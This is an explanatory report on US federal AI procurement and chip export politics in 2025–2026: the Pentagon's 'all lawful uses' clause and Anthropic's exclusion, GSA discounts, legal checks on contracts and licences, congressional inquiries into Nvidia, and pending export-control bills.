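| Developer | First offer | Offer in late November 2026 |
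|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, August 2025 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, August 2025 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, August 2025 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency, September 2025 | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

xAI got in despite an obvious problem with its product. In July 2025, days before the Pentagon announced its award to the company, Grok had posted praise of Hitler on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk thanked Trump and his administration when GSA added Grok in September, according to MeriTalk. But GSA's own announcement called Grok the final frontier model to join its list, so xAI was catching up with its rivals and not overtaking them. It also charged the least. This looks more like a buyer that accepted every major developer than one that rewarded carelessness or friendship.

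Anthropic's deal with GSA survived the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. GSA expanded it on 27 October 2026, eight months after Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports Anthropic's figures that weekly users of its government product had increased about eightfold since February, and use by federal civilian agencies about twentyfold in a year. Officials have the most freedom to favour a company in sole-source awards. The health department planned to make such an award to Anthropic for Claude models, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026).

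Anthropic estimated that the new discount would save the government $1 billion. If that saving comes entirely from the 40% discount, agencies would still pay about $1.5 billion, more than seven times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost.

### Does the Pentagon choose the loosest terms?

The Pentagon openly prefers suppliers that don't restrict how it uses their technology. It said in its May announcement that American leadership depends on developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" in military missions.

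The "all lawful uses" clause excludes developers that refuse it, but there is little sign that the Pentagon ranks the others by how much they allow. OpenAI kept more control than Google and signed two months earlier. The amount of work each company received afterwards would be a better test, but the Pentagon has not disclosed it.

The clause also seems to matter more than access. Trump had Amodei to dinner in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Two months later, government lawyers were still defending the designation in court. So the dinner did not get Anthropic back into the Pentagon while it kept its two restrictions. Altman attended White House events, but OpenAI was also willing to accept the clause, so it is unclear whether his access helped.

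Reflection's selection is the hardest to explain by contract terms alone. The Nvidia-backed startup had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon chose it. In a letter, Warren asked Hegseth what criteria his officials had used, and whether any of them had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. The letter includes no evidence that they had. The Pentagon says it wants many suppliers so that it never depends on one. After its experience with Claude, that is a believable reason to risk choosing a newcomer.

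### Did other developers soften their terms out of fear?

OpenAI and Google had both dropped their strictest military policies before Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Competition for defence work probably explains these changes better than fear of Hegseth does.

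Google's April contract is the one most likely to have been influenced by fear of punishment. It came two months after Anthropic was punished and is looser than OpenAI's. Nolan reports that Google can now argue that refusing the Pentagon's language would carry serious legal and business risks. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after staff protested. This time it went ahead despite an open letter signed by about 600 employees, and later by around a thousand. But current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and tighter control of internal communication had left staff with less power, which would have made the contract easier to sign even without Anthropic's example.

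Warren cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements would pressure Anthropic into accepting the clause too. Anthropic still hadn't accepted it by December.

Pressure from customers and employees, by contrast, pushed OpenAI towards somewhat stricter terms. Its deal led to boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for having looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and within three days the company had got the stronger surveillance clause, even though everyone in the industry knew what had happened to Anthropic.

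Google also turned down some military work without visible punishment. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon still signed the classified agreement with it in April. Leaving a competition is much less provocative than telling the military how it may use a product it already has, but Google's case suggests that a developer can quietly decline particular projects.

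Fear probably affects companies more when they have more to lose. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in its share offering that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, and it could afford to refuse partly because it had so many other customers.

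### Money, data and influence

Each of the July 2025 contracts was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it averaged at most $100 million a year. At the height of the dispute in February 2026, the company's annualised revenue was about $14 billion, according to Particle News, and the contract could have added at most 0.7% to that. By the end of October, annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, or about $222 million a day, which was more than the maximum value of the entire two-year contract.

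Sums like these won't determine which of the largest companies builds the best model. But a Pentagon contract might help a startup such as Reflection attract investors and customers, even if the contract itself brings in little money.

The data could be worth more. Under the contracts that The Intercept obtained, the military may give all four developers test datasets for its own tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The stated purpose includes "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A developer can use this material to find and fix its model's failures at military work. It is less clear that this would improve the model at anything else, and the documents don't show how much data the military shared.

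Influence may be the most valuable of the three. The developers agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief officials on what future models will do, run simulated crises with them and forecast the risks of their own products. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon also planned a working group of leading developers, cloud companies and officials. A contract in effect gives a developer regular access to military officials, though not to the White House. An excluded developer loses that access, so the Pentagon stopped taking this kind of advice from the one frontier developer that had publicly refused to allow fully autonomous weapons.

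Some critics see little value in developers' advice. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. She said they have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have emphasised risks that suit them, such as an arms race. If she is right, including Anthropic would not have made the Pentagon much more careful.

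### What did refusing cost Anthropic?

Anthropic feared the designation much more than the loss of its contract. It thought the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times the contract's ceiling. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, according to the Miami Herald.

The losses did not show up in its overall results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the number of customers spending at least $1 million a year rose from 500 at the end of February to more than 1,000 by early April. Annualised revenue grew almost sixfold in eight months.

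| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About $14 billion |
| End of May | $47 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion |

Anthropic's estimate may still have been right. A judge temporarily blocked the government-wide measures in March, before they could do their full damage, and the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. But Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring and was renting capacity from several companies, some of it in a data centre linked to Musk. When a company can't serve everyone who wants its product, it loses less revenue when some customers leave, because others use the freed capacity.

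Anthropic may have won some customers by refusing the Pentagon. On 28 February Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's American store, according to LightSource. But free downloads are worth little by themselves, and most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses, particularly those using its coding assistant. Paul Smith, its chief commercial officer, said that some customers respected the company for showing its principles, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. It is unclear whether Anthropic recruited anyone because of the dispute, since the one senior departure from OpenAI doesn't show where people went.

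Investors were nervous in June, after the Commerce Department's order took Fable offline. Fortune (2026) asked whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion reflected the risk that the government would shut down its main product overnight. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that something similar could happen again and that official hostility could drive away customers and partners.

In February Hegseth tried to forbid military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but investors still bought its shares in November. The offering, the largest on record, raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Rai, *Anthropic IPO*). The banks then took up their option on extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion. Google and Microsoft, which had both signed the Pentagon's May agreements, were among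 the companies that invested in a separate $26 billion private sale.

Anthropic, the most prominent developer to refuse the clause, raised more money than any company before it despite being excluded. But this is only one case, and it is unusual because businesses badly wanted Anthropic's product and a court blocked most of the penalties within a month. Even so, the company lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter and has committed nearly $900 billion to computing power, so it needs to keep growing. A smaller developer facing the same threat might have signed, or might have failed before it could win in court. The penalty could therefore discourage restrictions throughout the industry even though it did little lasting harm to Anthropic.

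### Which developers are the cautious ones?

The question assumes that people can tell cautious developers from careless ones. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third. It also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because other developers relaxed their models' safeguards and relied on usage policies. This may be partly right, since Anthropic had a looser policy for the Pentagon than for the public. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked message, but in a statement published by Anthropic he later apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

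The sacrifices each company has made are better evidence of its caution than its statements. Anthropic lost its military business and risked billions of dollars to keep its restrictions. OpenAI might refuse if the Pentagon crossed one of its red lines, and it says it could end the agreement, but it has not yet had to choose between those lines and a contract, at least in public.

Anthropic's restrictions allowed extensive military use. US Central Command used its models to help identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth's ban, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by The Intercept. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows a model to suggest targets to a human, and it doesn't ensure that the developer learns what happens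 afterwards.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks AI companies' warnings about future catastrophe draw attention away from how AI is used now. "These systems are already used to kill people," she told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). By her standard, the difference between Anthropic and its rivals is fairly small.

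Other critics care more about how developers build the models than about how customers use them. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people signed the statement within days.

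Some of the charges are easy to confirm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Its prospectus also presents Claude's role in building the next Claude as a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken state AI bills in California and New York. The centre makes a stronger claim in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that Anthropic has pushed self-improving AI more aggressively than any other company. This is much harder to check because Anthropic's rivals also use AI to write code and don't all publish comparable figures.

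The statement doesn't show that the companies the Pentagon chose are any safer. Its signers include both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of putting competition ahead of safety, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported that when two nonprofits graded the main developers in July 2025, Anthropic came top in both rankings, but with only a C+ and 35 points out of 100. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

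On military use, Anthropic accepted the largest known loss, OpenAI kept some limits and Google kept fewer. On how developers build their models, the evidence doesn't show that either Anthropic or OpenAI is clearly more cautious. The Pentagon's clause concerns only use. It penalised Anthropic for caution in the area where its record is strongest, and it would have equally penalised a developer that was just as cautious about use but reckless in every other respect.

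## What limits the influence of company leaders?

Most of the legal checks on federal contracts and export licences exist to protect companies from unfair treatment, and they do much less to protect the public from favours to companies. For example, a company that loses a Pentagon contract can usually ask somebody outside the Pentagon to review the decision, but a person who thinks Nvidia got an export licence too easily usually can't ask for an outside review.

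### Protests by losing bidders

Only a company that bid for a contract, or would have bid, can protest it. If the company files a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) soon enough after the award, the contracting agency must normally stop work on the contract until GAO decides, which takes up to 100 days. GAO can only recommend a remedy, such as judging the bids again, but agencies nearly always comply. About half of protesters get some form of relief, often because the agency corrects a mistake before GAO rules.

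A company that loses a contract can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, as Amazon did in 2019 after the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon argued that Trump had interfered because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. A judge halted work on the contract in February 2020 because of an apparent error in how the Pentagon had evaluated one of Microsoft's price scenarios, rather than because of Trump's alleged interference. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Its inspector general's office found no sign that anyone had pressured the officials who picked Microsoft, but it couldn't establish what the White House had said to more senior people because government lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about it. A lawsuit can therefore undo an award without anyone finding out whether the president influenced it.

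Protests are even weaker against other transaction agreements, such as OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award in 2025. GAO doesn't regard these agreements as procurement contracts, so it reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use one, not whether the right company won. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about whether they can hear such cases. Oracle won a rare protest in 2018, when GAO found that the Army had turned a cloud-computing prototype into a production deal without providing for this in the original agreement.

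A developer that objects to an "all lawful uses" clause could protest before bids are due, arguing that the clause unnecessarily restricts competition. It would probably lose, because GAO gives the military a lot of freedom to decide what it needs. The *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Warren's office describes a provision that would require the Pentagon to hold competitions for AI and cloud services, but this wouldn't help a developer that rejects a term every bidder must accept.

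Rivals also can't protest purchases they don't know about. Agencies often buy AI through cloud companies and resellers, so the developer's name may not appear on the contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) lists only one contract with Anthropic in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960.

A company excluded under FASCSA can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic petitioned and lost, although it won its separate case over Section 3252. The designation had been in force for more than six months when the D.C. Circuit ruled, and a smaller supplier might not have lasted that long.

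### Who can challenge an export licence?

Congress exempted export licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually review whether an agency acted reasonably. If BIS refuses a licence, the applicant can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, and his decision is final. An outsider who objects to an approval has no such appeal, and to sue would have to show a personal injury and argue that officials broke the Constitution or went entirely beyond their powers. Fear that exported chips will strengthen China's army doesn't count as a personal injury, because everyone in the country shares that risk.

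Outsiders seldom know which licensing decisions they might challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act keeps applications and decisions secret, even from freedom-of-information requests, unless the commerce secretary decides that publishing them is in the national interest. Some secrecy is reasonable, since applications name a company's customers and would be useful to its competitors. But the commerce secretary is also the official responsible for approving the licences, and so controls what the public can learn about those decisions.

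The act makes an exception to confidentiality for Congress. The chair of a committee responsible for export controls, or its senior minority member, can demand the records. The full committee may then publish them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Brian Mast used the act to release Nvidia's and AMD's licence records in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called this the most detailed public disclosure under the act, which dates only from 2018.

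BIS had approved those sales more than six months earlier, so publication could embarrass officials but came too late to influence their decisions.

### Bribery, ethics and lobbying law

Federal bribery law forbids officials from accepting anything of value in return for being influenced in an "official act", and forbids anyone from offering it. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of that phrase in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Bob McDonnell, while governor of Virginia, had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman and arranged meetings for him. The Court held unanimously that setting up a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not an official act by itself. A chief executive who paid only for a meeting with the president would probably not have committed bribery.

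In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal bribery law covering state and local officials does not forbid rewards given after the fact. The case concerned an Indiana mayor who took $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city had bought trucks from it. A separate law bans such rewards to federal officials, but it covers only what an official takes personally. A gift to the White House ballroom through a nonprofit would therefore be hard to prosecute under that ban, even if the donor meant it as thanks. The gift could still be a bribe, because bribery law also covers payments to other people and organisations, but prosecutors would have to prove a corrupt exchange.

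*Trump v. United States* (2024) made bribery involving the president much harder to prove. The Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. It also barred prosecutors from using testimony or private records of the president or his advisers to probe an official act.

Company leaders have no such immunity, but the Justice Department decides whether to charge them, and the president appoints and can dismiss the department's leaders. Mollman reports that a department official said on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring bribery charges, so a later administration could decide to charge them unless Trump issued a pardon first.

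David Sacks needed waivers from a criminal conflict-of-interest law, but that law does not apply to the president or vice president, partly because nobody else can do a president's job if he recuses himself. Trump could therefore legally set chip policy while his accounts held Nvidia shares.

Howard Lutnick has no such exemption. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Who owns the holdings will matter, because the law counts those of a spouse or a minor child but not those of an adult child.

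Lobbying law can leave a chief executive's calls to the president undisclosed. Each quarter, companies report their lobbying spending and the agencies their registered lobbyists contacted. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week could spend about 150 hours a quarter on lobbying, including preparation, without having to register. A few calls a year would take far less time. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, is more likely to have passed that threshold because he spoke to officials several times a day. But even registered lobbyists don't have to report what they tell officials.

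### The missing records

Nobody outside the government can force the White House to publish its visitor logs. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover records of visits to the president's own office, so Obama's disclosures were voluntary. Trump ended them in April 2017. His communications director cited "grave national security risks and privacy concerns", Financial Advisor reported. Biden resumed publication, but Trump has published no logs in his second term. The act does cover cabinet departments, so journalists can request Lutnick's diary, though they may wait a long time for it.

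Logs would have missed most of Huang's private contact with Trump anyway, because it took place by phone. Huang testified that he rarely exchanged texts with Trump and never emailed him. Other Nvidia employees usually attended their in-person meetings, but when Trump phoned, Huang went elsewhere to talk alone. He also acknowledged changing the settings on some of his messages. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires presidents and their staff to preserve records of official business, but it places no such duty on the people they call. According to Gregory Meeks in Hindustan Times, Huang has routinely deleted his messages but has now promised to keep them.

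Without records, accounts of even simple facts can differ. Mast said after the interview that Huang had not been in contact with Trump since his reinstatement. But in the transcript, Huang said that the two had spoken in the days before his appearance, though not about the hearing, according to a Hindustan Times summary of Politico's reporting.

Politico also reported that the White House gave Huang its guidance after his lawyers emailed the White House counsel's office to ask for a "quick call". The deputy counsel, Sean Hayes, ruled out a claim of executive privilege, a president's right to keep some discussions of official decisions confidential. He also asked the lawyers to send on any questions that the executive branch could more appropriately answer. A White House official called such advice routine. Hayes didn't order Huang to withhold anything, but even a polite request to be careful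 was hard to ignore because Nvidia still needed licences from the administration.

A Justice Department opinion from August argues that executive privilege can cover confidential talks between a president and private advisers, according to Exame's *Casa Branca não orienta CEO da Nvidia a invocar sigilo no Congresso* (2026). But no court has extended the privilege to private citizens like Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, according to CNN reporting in Fakti.bg's *Jensen Huang May Remain Silent Before Congress Because of Trump*.

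On 20 November Trump signed *Executive Order 14438*, which covers any federal contractor that Congress asks about its dealings with the executive branch. The contractor must tell the White House at once and withhold whatever officials say is privileged, or risk losing its contracts, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*. All the leading AI developers sell to the government, so the order could restrict most of the witnesses Congress would want to hear from. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) points out that Congress can still subpoena them and hold them in contempt. But Congress depends on the Justice Department to prosecute contempt, and a civil lawsuit to enforce a subpoena can take years.

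### The congressional inquiries

Congress has nevertheless found out more than anyone else, because two House committees and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's leaders. Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate committee on 17 December. Senate Republicans quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony* said he had refused to attend a hearing planned for 10 December. The committee then announced a closed session, and he later agreed to a public one. CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* reports that the senators authorised a subpoena in case he changes his mind. A senior official has said that the White House may be less willing to waive privilege for Lutnick than it was for Huang.

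Thom Tillis, who proposed the subpoena, and the chairs of all three committees are Republicans. They presumably found it easier to confront the administration over a suspected Chinese spy than over an ordinary favour to a company. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will then be able to issue subpoenas without Republican help. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, has already called for Lutnick's impeachment.

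A congressional inquiry can make officials and companies act sooner, though it can't revoke a licence. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November, about a year and a half after officials first considered listing Megaspeed. Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls and a new post of chief compliance officer. It also said it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can track its chips, although an industry group it belongs to had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. All of this happened before Huang answered any questions in Congress. However, the press had exposed the scandal before the committees took it up, so these steps can't be attributed to the committees alone.

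### Bills to limit executive discretion

Congress usually attaches export restrictions to the annual defence bill because that bill has passed every year for decades. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Negotiators removed it after the White House and Nvidia opposed it. Jim Banks, the act's Republican champion in the Senate, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. A company with access to the White House can therefore help defeat laws that would make that access less useful.

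Nvidia has done worse this year. On 3 December, just before Huang's hearing, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills into the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither chamber had voted on the text yet. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the administration had not endorsed the bills but had suggested changes.

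| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Extend controls on chipmaking equipment to allies' companies | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House |
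| AI Guardrails Act | Bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, or for lethal drone strikes without human authorisation | Proposed in the Senate |
| Liccardo amendment | Stop agencies punishing AI companies over disputes | Announced in March |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, but the bill has changed a lot since then. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the original bill gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped a foreign arms sale under the similar procedure on which Mast modelled the bill, so the notice would mostly have brought delay and publicity.

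The later version bans the sales. Lau and colleagues say the ban would be permanent, but Eastland, writing three days later, says it would last at least 18 months. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would change nothing at first, but it would stop him from approving those sales later after a call from a company leader. The administration could still decide whether to allow H200 sales.

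The Remote Access Security Act would instead give officials more discretion, since Commerce's present authority over remote use is doubtful.

Companies that the government wants to exclude have less to hope for. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, planned to amend the Defense Production Act to protect AI suppliers from retaliation, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), but his party was then in the minority. The AI Guardrails Act, one of several Senate proposals on military AI that MeriTalk describes, would address the cause of the dispute with the Pentagon. If the law banned mass surveillance and autonomous killing, an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude them too, and developers would not need to insist on their own restrictions.

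### The case for presidential discretion

Critics of these bills argue that Congress is too slow and clumsy to manage technology exports. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and advertised them that way. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

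The satellite case is a good warning about rigid laws, since Congress took about 14 years to restore the president's power to relax the rule, but it is a weaker argument against this ban. Beijing is already pushing its companies towards domestic chips, and Huawei grew while American policy was loosening. An 18-month limit would also force Congress to reconsider the ban much sooner.

Discretion lets a president correct mistakes quickly, too. Lutnick's order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Repealing a law would have taken far longer, and winning a court case probably would have as well. Intelligence about a buyer or a model may also be too sensitive to discuss in open court.

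People also disagree about who should decide on federal contracts and export licences. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, complained that the AI OVERWATCH Act would take control of chip exports from the president and give Congress a veto. David Sacks endorsed a similar complaint. Trump won a national election, unlike the officials at BIS or the judges who hear bid protests, but Congress is also elected, and the Constitution gives it the power to regulate foreign trade.

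Voters can judge a president's decisions only if they know about them. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Mast did not release the licence records until 16 days after the election, and two weeks later Huang described his bargaining with Trump over the 25% payment. Trump cannot run again, so voters can now punish only his party. Publishing records of meetings afterwards would help voters without slowing any decision, and Obama still met whomever he liked when his White House did this.
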